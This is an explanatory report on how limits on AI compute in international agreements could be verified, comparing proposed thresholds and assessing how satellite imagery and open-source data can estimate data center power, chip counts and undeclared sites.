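# Verifying limits on AI compute: how well chips, die area, memory, power and training FLOP can be checked

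## What would be counted and who could check it

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training one of the largest models occupies tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Few firms can make these processors, and large numbers of them draw as much electricity as a town. Because compute has these physical requirements, several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap it to restrain dangerous AI development, much as arms control treaties cap missiles.

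A limit on AI compute is of little use unless each party can check whether the others comply. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, and suggest that states might be much more willing to agree to rules they can reliably check. So what a treaty counts matters, as well as how high it sets the limit. It could count AI chips, their die area, memory or power draw, or the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some of these are far easier for an outsider to check than others, but the easiest to check may not be the best indicators of what a model can do.

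The United States and China are the hard case because they are rivals and their hardware is diverging. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that some Chinese developers train on a mix of domestic chips and chips from the American firm Nvidia, and that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors.

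Talks between the US and Chinese governments have not reached compute limits. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing AI dialogue, but a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The only specific understanding to emerge was that humans would stay involved in military decisions, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that there was no public account of how anyone would monitor this.

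### From silicon wafer to training run

The five quantities are linked by a physical chain that starts at a chip plant, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers, discs usually 300 millimetres across. Each wafer is then cut into dies, the small rectangles that carry the circuits. Die area is the surface area of a chip's logic dies, in square millimetres. A packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data the processor works on. The finished package is an accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C.

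Installed in servers, accelerators draw power and perform arithmetic. FLOP counts the operations and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. Over the length of a training run they add up to training FLOP, the total operations spent on training one model:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak throughput that the workload achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

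An H100 has a logic die of 814 square millimetres and 80 gigabytes of HBM, and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore has about 8.1 square metres of logic die and 800 terabytes of HBM. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of about 10 megawatts for the power of a cluster this size. If the cluster ran for 90 days at 40% utilization, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

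| Quantity | Kind | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | stock | 10,000 |
| Die area | stock | 8.1 million mm², or about 8 m² |
| High-bandwidth memory | stock | 800 terabytes |
| Power | rate | about 10 MW |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit | rate | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Energy over 90 days | cumulative | about 22 gigawatt-hours |
| Training FLOP over 90 days | cumulative | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

The logic dies in such a cluster would together cover the floor of a small bedroom. A wafer has room for a little over 60 dies of this size, so the cluster would need about 160 wafers if every die worked, and more in practice because some are defective.

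Each unit needs a definition before anyone can count it. "Chip" can mean a package or a die inside it. An H100 package contains one large logic die, while Ascend 910C packages and those of Nvidia's newer B200 contain two. Counting die area avoids this ambiguity, but a square millimetre made with an old production process counts the same as one made with a new process, which fits more transistors into the same space. Memory can mean capacity in gigabytes or the speed at which data moves in and out. Power can mean IT power, which servers and network equipment use, or the power used by the whole facility, including cooling. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with 10 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 draws 13 MW from the grid.

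Throughput depends on the number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a limit in FLOP/s that doesn't specify the format is uncertain by a factor of two. US export rules address this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the rate by the bit length, so halving the precision and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. Another common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of hardware as the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit throughput. Inspectors can use it to compare Nvidia and Huawei chips by their specifications, if they trust the specifications of both.

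The definition of training FLOP is the most open to dispute. Developers first pretrain a model to build its basic capabilities, then post-train it for particular tasks, and a treaty has to specify whether both phases count. It also has to address distillation, in which developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, because the student's training FLOP doesn't include the operations used to train the teacher.

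### Stocks, rates and running totals

Chips, die area and memory are stocks that persist for years, so an inspector who arrives in June can still count what a company installed in January. Power and FLOP/s are rates, so someone must measure the actual rate while the machines are running. The maximum rate is easier to check because it depends on the transformers, cooling plant and chips, which an inspector can examine even when the site is idle.

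Training FLOP and energy are totals that accumulate over time, so no one can measure them directly afterward. Someone must have recorded them throughout, or must reconstruct them from other records. The size of a finished model's file does not indicate how long the training lasted.

A known stock of chips puts a ceiling on the later quantities in the chain. 10,000 H100s cannot perform more than about 8 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 90 days, even at full utilization. Later quantities constrain earlier ones much less, because a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations could have taken 10,000 chips for 90 days or 1,000 chips for 900. The ceiling also doesn't establish what the operations were for, since the same accelerators can train models one month and answer customers' queries the next. Training FLOP is measured for a model, while the other four quantities are measured for equipment at a site, and a run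 may use several sites or share one with many other runs.

A national ceiling could count the chips on a country's soil or the chips its companies use, and the two counts differ because developers rent computing power across borders. An analyst told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centers outside China equipped with Nvidia chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such remote access for companies headquartered in China. Satellites and inspections can help check the number of chips on a country's soil, but checking how many its companies use also requires knowledge of rental contracts.

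### The ceilings that researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four give numerical thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), which is a draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Some thresholds mark where prohibition starts, and others mark where regulation starts. Regulation means monitoring in the draft treaty and licensing in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The H100 counts in brackets below assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

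| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Capacity prohibited above | Training regulated above | Capacity regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ in post-training | – | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000) |

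All four proposals limit training FLOP, and three also limit capacity, which in practice means limiting chips. None sets a threshold in megawatts, square millimetres or gigabytes. The thresholds range enormously in scale, starting at sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers and draw about 16 kilowatts. The upper end can be compared with the most powerful systems of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues put at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have stopped growth at about that level, Scher and colleagues would ban runs a tenth that size, and the other two proposals would allow runs a hundred times that size.

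Proposals also differ in how long the largest lawful cluster would need to break the training limit. At full speed, that time is the training limit divided by the capacity limit. For Miotti and colleagues it is 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, or nearly eight years at 40% utilization. A checker who was sure about capacity would then hardly need to measure training, as long as nobody combined several clusters for one run. Aguirre's figures give 10⁷ seconds, which is 116 days at full speed or about 290 days at 40%. A lawful cluster could therefore exceed the training limit within a year, so someone would have to check the training itself.

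Scher and colleagues would leave very little compute unmonitored. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the level of training compute they would prohibit, but it would pass 10²² operations, where they would start monitoring training, in about 18 days.

These numbers would also change over time, so checks that are adequate when an agreement is signed may fail some years later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, which means the threshold has to come down too, while better hardware fits the same compute into smaller buildings.

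### National technical means and what lies beyond them

Earlier arms control agreements also had to settle who could check compliance and how. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Neither side would admit inspectors, so both agreements relied on "national technical means" of verification, a phrase they left undefined. It covers the tools a state uses to monitor another without its consent or help, mainly satellites and signals intelligence. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment.

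The interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) because satellites could count them. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see inside a missile, and both countries went on to put more warheads on each missile. A compute treaty could go wrong in the same way if negotiators chose a metric only because it was easy to observe.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of checking an AI agreement by whose cooperation they need. The first class, national technical means, is broader than it was in Cold War usage. It includes remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, all of which they think a state could use without the suspected state's approval. Access-dependent methods need that approval because they involve inspecting data centers, chip plants and AI developers. Hardware-dependent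 methods need agreed rules about the chips themselves, which would report their location or send a notification when someone used them for a prohibited purpose. These methods also need the major manufacturers to take part, including both Nvidia and Huawei for a treaty between the United States and China. Some of the hardware still needs research and development, and its effectiveness in real use is unknown.

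The classes are less distinct than the scheme implies. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring as unilateral because a state could obtain grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten say that monitoring power consumption requires the utility's cooperation, and they separate aircraft from satellites because a state can refuse overflight. Their stricter reading is safer for planning a treaty between the United States and China, because the treaty cannot rely on espionage, even though an intelligence service may well obtain Chinese grid records.

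An inspector inside a data center can establish how large it is, but Wasil and colleagues think that detecting a prohibited training run there would probably also require chips that keep activity logs. Checking training FLOP would then combine two classes of method.

### Five tests of observability

Observability here means how accurately an outside party can determine a quantity, how much access they need to do so, and how hard the result is to falsify. Wasil and colleagues say a method should warn of a violation reliably and before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Splitting these requirements into five makes the metrics easier to compare.

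First, the error in the measured quantity must be small relative to the limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects industry data, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times the size of the 10,000-chip cluster that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit, so an error of 5 percent, though respectable for a market statistic, would be too large to verify their limit.

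The three classes differ in whether the checking state can act alone, must enter the other state's buildings, or must have a say in how that state's chips are designed.

The difficulty of falsification is how much money, time and labor a state would need to make the reading wrong. Buying chips through a shell company takes little effort. Burying a data center and pumping its heat into a large body of water, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues describe, takes years of construction and many workers, any of whom might reveal it. Domestic chip production evades customs data without any falsified document, because the chips never cross a border.

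How much reporting delay is acceptable depends on how quickly a limit could be breached. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. An annual declaration could disclose such a run eleven months after it ended, which is far too late for a limit on training. Annual declarations might be enough for a limit on chips, because a large stock takes longer to build up.

The last test is whether a method catches undeclared amounts as well as declared ones. A meter in a declared data center may be accurate to within a percent but gives no information about a second site that the state never reported. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, enforcement would first break down in detecting undeclared compute. They judge that outsiders can mostly find undisguised facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000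 if a state tries to conceal them. They caution that the lower figure rests on a single analysis of open sources and that intelligence agencies may do better. To find a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, the agencies would have to detect sites about 600 times smaller than that lower figure.

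## What satellite images reveal about a known data center

An analyst who knows where a data center is can estimate its power capacity from satellite images, without the owner's help. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and at most large AI sites the cooling equipment that removes it is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The amount and type of cooling equipment indicate how much power the servers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute makes this estimate for its database of AI data centers and how the results compare with figures from other sources.

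### Resolution and visible equipment

What an image shows depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres. These show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof, but a cooling fan 5.5 metres across is only about half a pixel wide. At 30 centimetres, the same fan is 18 pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) puts the minimum for identifying equipment at 50 centimetres, and says that the small fans on some cooling units are distinct only at better than 30. A recent image this sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a research institute but very little for a government.

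| Equipment | Appearance from above | What an analyst can infer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks of units with large round fans | Heat the site can remove | Other coolers with large fans look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Box-shaped units with a grid of small fans | Heat the site can remove | Fans blur together in coarser images |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow rectangles without fans | Rough peak load | The rating of each generator is not visible |
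| Substation | Open grey lot with transformers and cables, or a plain building | Power available from the grid | It may serve neighboring sites |

A warehouse can be as large as a data hall, so analysts look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together. A warehouse usually has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead. Substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings, so an analyst used to open-air substations in the United States could miss them.

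Backup generators are a weak guide to how much power a data center uses. Many owners install enough to cover the whole peak load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less. Each generator's rating also usually has to come from a permit.

A substation's capacity is easier to estimate from satellite images if a similar one nearby has a published capacity. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. A later image showed another of about the same size, and the Federation of American Scientists used the published figure to estimate that its capacity was also roughly 150 MW. The utility's announcements support the estimate, although the first substation turned out to supply 142 MW.

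### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI therefore relies mainly on cooling equipment. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas convert the result into electric power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

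facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power.

Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and other very large cloud companies. For other owners it assumes 1.4 unless it has better information. Using the wrong one of these two values changes the estimate of facility power by about a sixth.

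Epoch AI illustrates the first step with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, for every three gallons a minute. The permit figure therefore equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the model's estimate was off by less than 1%.

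This is an impressive match, but it tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's record for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists an IT power of 79 MW for each of the three completed buildings. The towers could remove more than two and a half times that much heat. There is a similar gap at another Google site, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, where the third building also has seven towers and Epoch AI gives a total of 237 MW for three buildings, again 79 MW each. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser equipment later. An image can't show which, and treating the cooling capacity as the IT power would greatly overestimate how much computing the building does.

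### How large the errors are

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, so, judging by product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. The institute has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

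That range probably understates the method's error somewhat. Epoch AI says its largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The error for a new site, especially one with unfamiliar equipment, could fall outside the range. More broadly, Epoch AI claims that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At that level of confidence, an estimate of 100 MW means a true value between about 71 and 140 MW. An inspector could tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but could not show that a 120 MW site had exceeded a 100 MW limit.

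Estimates of a data center's power capacity can span a wide range even when its location, owner and purpose are all public. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations from the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

The equipment at the site also changed. In Epoch AI's later record, *Colossus 1*, the estimate of IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025, when an image showed that xAI had removed some chillers and had not yet connected a new substation. The estimate returned to 340 MW in November, and by February 2026 only cooling towers remained in use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the whole site and stated that the site had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, which is roughly consistent with the estimate.

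The neighboring site, Colossus 2, allows a better test. Images from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers there, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates could support about 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns the site, reported in a stock market filing that the first cluster there had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers that hold the accelerators, and adds networking and other equipment to reach an IT power of 239 MW. The cooling estimate is 5% below SpaceX's figure and 16% below Epoch AI's figure for IT power. By June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW, compared with the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated from the filing. SpaceX had strong reason to give investors accurate numbers, but a state evading a treaty would not publish anything comparable.

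Combining sources helps narrow the uncertainty. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from Epoch's models of cooling equipment and chips. Because Epoch's database combines sources in this way, its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well an analyst would do with images alone, which may be all that is available for a Chinese site.

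### When the cooling model fails

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than miscounting fans. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the rows of large fans for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. It realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building an IT power of 369 MW, about a quarter of the first estimate.

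Cooling towers and dry coolers look alike from above, but a cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away a great deal of heat, while a dry cooler blows air past sealed pipes. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on Fairwater, two "fins" beside the main buildings hold closed-loop dry coolers, and dry cooling serves over 90% of the facility. A checker would need to know which type of cooling a site uses before using the fan count. In this case the building's size revealed the error, but an estimate that was doubled instead of quadrupled might have looked plausible.

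Some sites have no obvious cooling fans outside to count. One example is the standard Amazon Web Services building, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, because the heat becomes harder to remove. Water-cooled chillers are also usually hidden indoors, although they often release their heat through cooling towers outside.

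Researchers disagree about how easily an owner could hide a data center's cooling. Epoch AI argued in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the massive chillers of a large AI site are hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected a state to have little trouble hiding the difference in cooling between an AI data center and an ordinary one. They were considering clusters of about 5,000 H100s, which need around 6 MW, while the sites in Epoch AI's announcement were approaching a gigawatt.

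Both views can be right, because they concern sites of different sizes. The smaller sites are closer to the proposed treaty limits, such as Miotti and colleagues' cap of roughly 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centers can occupy ordinary commercial buildings and may lack distinctive equipment outside. So there is little evidence that the method works at the size where a treaty would need it most, even when the checker knows the address.

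### Following construction and operation

Repeated images can reveal delays that an owner does not announce. The Federation of American Scientists followed construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the announcement by showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it.

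Khazna's next announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the building's steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations. In late August, part of the eastern end still had no steel. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. Images from the spring and summer showed that the site could not meet the original date.

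Slow construction makes a treaty easier to verify. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, reaching one gigawatt of facility power took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Someone who checked images every month or two would see a site of that size growing long before it was finished. Converting an existing building can be quicker because the shell is already there. xAI put Colossus in a former factory and, according to Epoch AI, had 100,000 H100-equivalents running there less than five months after work began.

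Once a building is finished, it is harder to tell from images what is happening inside. At Fairwater, the first building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete from above in September 2025. Microsoft did not declare the site operational until April 2026, and Epoch AI took the operational date from the company's post. An analyst with only images might have counted the building about seven months too early.

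The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to tracking a data center's operations, because a completed site changes little on the outside and parked cars show only that staff are present. Epoch AI has found another sign of operation in the colors of moving fans. Some satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving object appears in a different place in each color. Upstream Tech's *Strange sightings in satellite imagery* explains the effect with an airplane that appears as several colored copies.

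Spinning fans leave similar traces. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colored artifacts on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts no working capacity at a site where only a few fans show the artifacts and construction equipment is still present. A clear trace shows that a fan is turning but not how fast, so analysts can't work out how much heat it is removing or how hard the chips are working.

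### What thermal and radar images add

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they are better suited to showing whether a site is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center is operating and to identify its cooling equipment. But drones have to fly close to the site, which a rival state would be unlikely to allow.

Satellites avoid this problem but show less detail. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows heat from cooling systems and substations. SatVu's Thomas Cobti told the space industry newsletter Payload that such images can show when a data center's air conditioning turns on, when particular substations start to emit heat, and when water cooling is in use.

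These claims come from a vendor and concern whether equipment is running. Converting the heat in an image into megawatts would require accounting for wind, weather and the type of cooling, which all affect how warm a surface becomes. SatVu advertised the Rockdale image as showing activity in near real time, but according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company had most likely captured it in 2023, before its first satellite failed. A replacement reached orbit in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects its images to show useful heat signatures from data halls, chillers and substations, but lists this as a subject for future research.

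Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out their own microwaves and record the echoes. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky, and the Federation of American Scientists describes cloud as a significant barrier in rainy regions. Radar could therefore help a checker follow construction without long gaps. It is still unclear how well radar distinguishes one kind of data center equipment from another, and it doesn't reveal the servers either, because the echoes come from roofs and outdoor machinery.

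### Why chips, die area and memory stay invisible

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists summarises their case as being that a site's chip count, chip type and power consumption are all hard to determine from images. The federation acknowledges that cameras cannot see indoor hardware, but argues that images still provide independent evidence of construction and visible infrastructure, and allow broad estimates of capacity.

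Epoch AI's results since then support the reply on power capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. They do not resolve the doubt about actual consumption, which may be well below capacity. Heim and Pilz's objection about chips still holds, with one partial exception. Images taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could use them to estimate the number of rows of racks, but not to identify the chips the owner later installs.

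When Epoch AI lacks direct information about the hardware, it infers the chip type from market data, using estimates of which chips the owner had recently acquired and assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power, the only figure taken from the satellite image, by the power each chip needs, including a share of the power for other equipment.

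This assumption has a large effect on the result. Epoch AI estimates that each completed Google building in Omaha has 79 MW of IT power, but that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in 2026, has 111,000. The difference isn't visible in the seven-tower design. Epoch AI expects a fifth building to add about 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with another 79 MW. An owner could also replace the chips in an old building without any change visible to a satellite.

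The difficulty is greater for China, where one company's sites may hold several generations of domestic chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center from 184 to 170 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It also cut its count of Ascend 910C chips from 118,000 to 104,700 and added 7,700 older Ascend 910B chips.

Estimates of die area and memory depend on the same guess, because an analyst can calculate them only from the number and type of chips. A 910C package contains two logic dies and a 910B contains one, so mistaking one model for the other doubles or halves the estimated number of dies, even if the package count is correct.

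## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

An inspector measuring a known data center already knows where it is, but an analyst looking for undeclared ones has to pick out a few sites from a huge number of similar buildings across a whole country. Even a low error rate can then produce far more false candidates than real ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, and five of them are undeclared AI data centers. A method that recognises all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the other buildings would list about 1,005 candidates, of which about 1,000 would be false. Someone would have to check each candidate by other means.

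Some of the false candidates would be data centers that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that over 80% of data center power went to non-AI work, though that share has probably fallen since. Cryptocurrency mines are also easy to confuse with AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Thermal images, such as SatVu's of a Texas bitcoin mine, don't show what the machines compute.

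A search for undeclared data centers in China would have to cover many sites. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a 2023 count of 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers, 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 14 national supercomputing centers. Strider, a company that sells intelligence to governments and businesses, has identified 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, 106 of them operational. The two counts use different categories, and neither includes an estimate of how many sites are missing.

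### How recognisable a site is at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment of facilities of four sizes with that of ordinary buildings, using a US government survey for the ordinary buildings. The last column gives their judgment of satellite search when the owner is not hiding anything.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings | Satellite search |
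|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | – | Works |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Breaks down |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | Breaks down |

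A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to find only if someone deliberately conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites would be only partly effective in that case, but they also consider a site this large difficult to hide. It would need about a tenth of the roughly one million chips they expect to remain untraced.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is small for a building with cooling towers, so a group of tall towers on the ground beside it would look odd. But the 3% figure still means 30,000 buildings for every million smaller ones, and an analyst would have to rely on the towers being much bigger than the rooftop units that some of those buildings have.

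The absence of cooling towers also doesn't rule out a data center. Many of Amazon's data centers, including the one in New Carlisle, Indiana, have no external cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents, about 80 times the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a conspicuous cooling plant. Its size makes it easy to notice anyway, but a search based only on cooling equipment could miss it.

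A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those at many hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. Cameras on aircraft could help tell some of these buildings apart because they capture finer detail and can view a building from the side, but they still show only the outside. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning.

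These comparisons cover American buildings. The Federation of American Scientists also based its guide to data center features mainly on American sites, and it warns that features and their arrangement vary widely. An analyst would need a similar survey of Chinese buildings before applying the percentages in China.

### Clymer's test of satellite search

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a tool for recognising data centers in satellite images, is the main evidence for a detection limit of about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

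Four misses are weak evidence about the true detection rate for small sites. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a detection limit of 4 MW as well as one of 10 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one site in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which could matter more than misses in a search of a whole country. Any such test also has to use data centers that someone has already located, which are probably easier to recognise than those a state has tried to hide.

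The result shows that satellite images can reveal ordinary data centers of treaty-relevant size, but a country with no flagged sites could still have undeclared ones.

### How much of the world's AI compute open sources have located

Epoch AI's database is a larger test of what outsiders can find. Epoch AI estimated that on 6 November 2026 the database covered 45% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited an earlier figure of 15% of frontier AI chips. The large increase suggests that many sites had been missing because researchers had not yet studied them.

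For the same reason, 45% is not a detection rate. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest. It acknowledges that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. So a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that anyone has hidden it.

Most of Epoch AI's searches start with a written clue. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those of an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers. In both cases, news reports had already narrowed the search from a continent to a county or a business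 park.

Epoch AI's database has thinner coverage outside the United States, even though it accepts smaller sites abroad to be more balanced. This matters for a treaty between the United States and China, because a Chinese analyst can start with American company announcements, local news and permits, while an American analyst looking for sites in China has less public information to use. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow this gap, but we can't tell by how much from the public database.

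### Why a 10 MW limit hides more compute each year

Suppose analysts could reliably find every site above 10 MW and none below it. The limit would still become less useful over time, because newer chips perform more operations for the same power. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. If a 10 MW site starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, then after *t* years a new site with the same power could have:

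H100-equivalents = 10,000 × 1.6ᵗ

| Years later | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Training FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 16,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 25,600 | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 41,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
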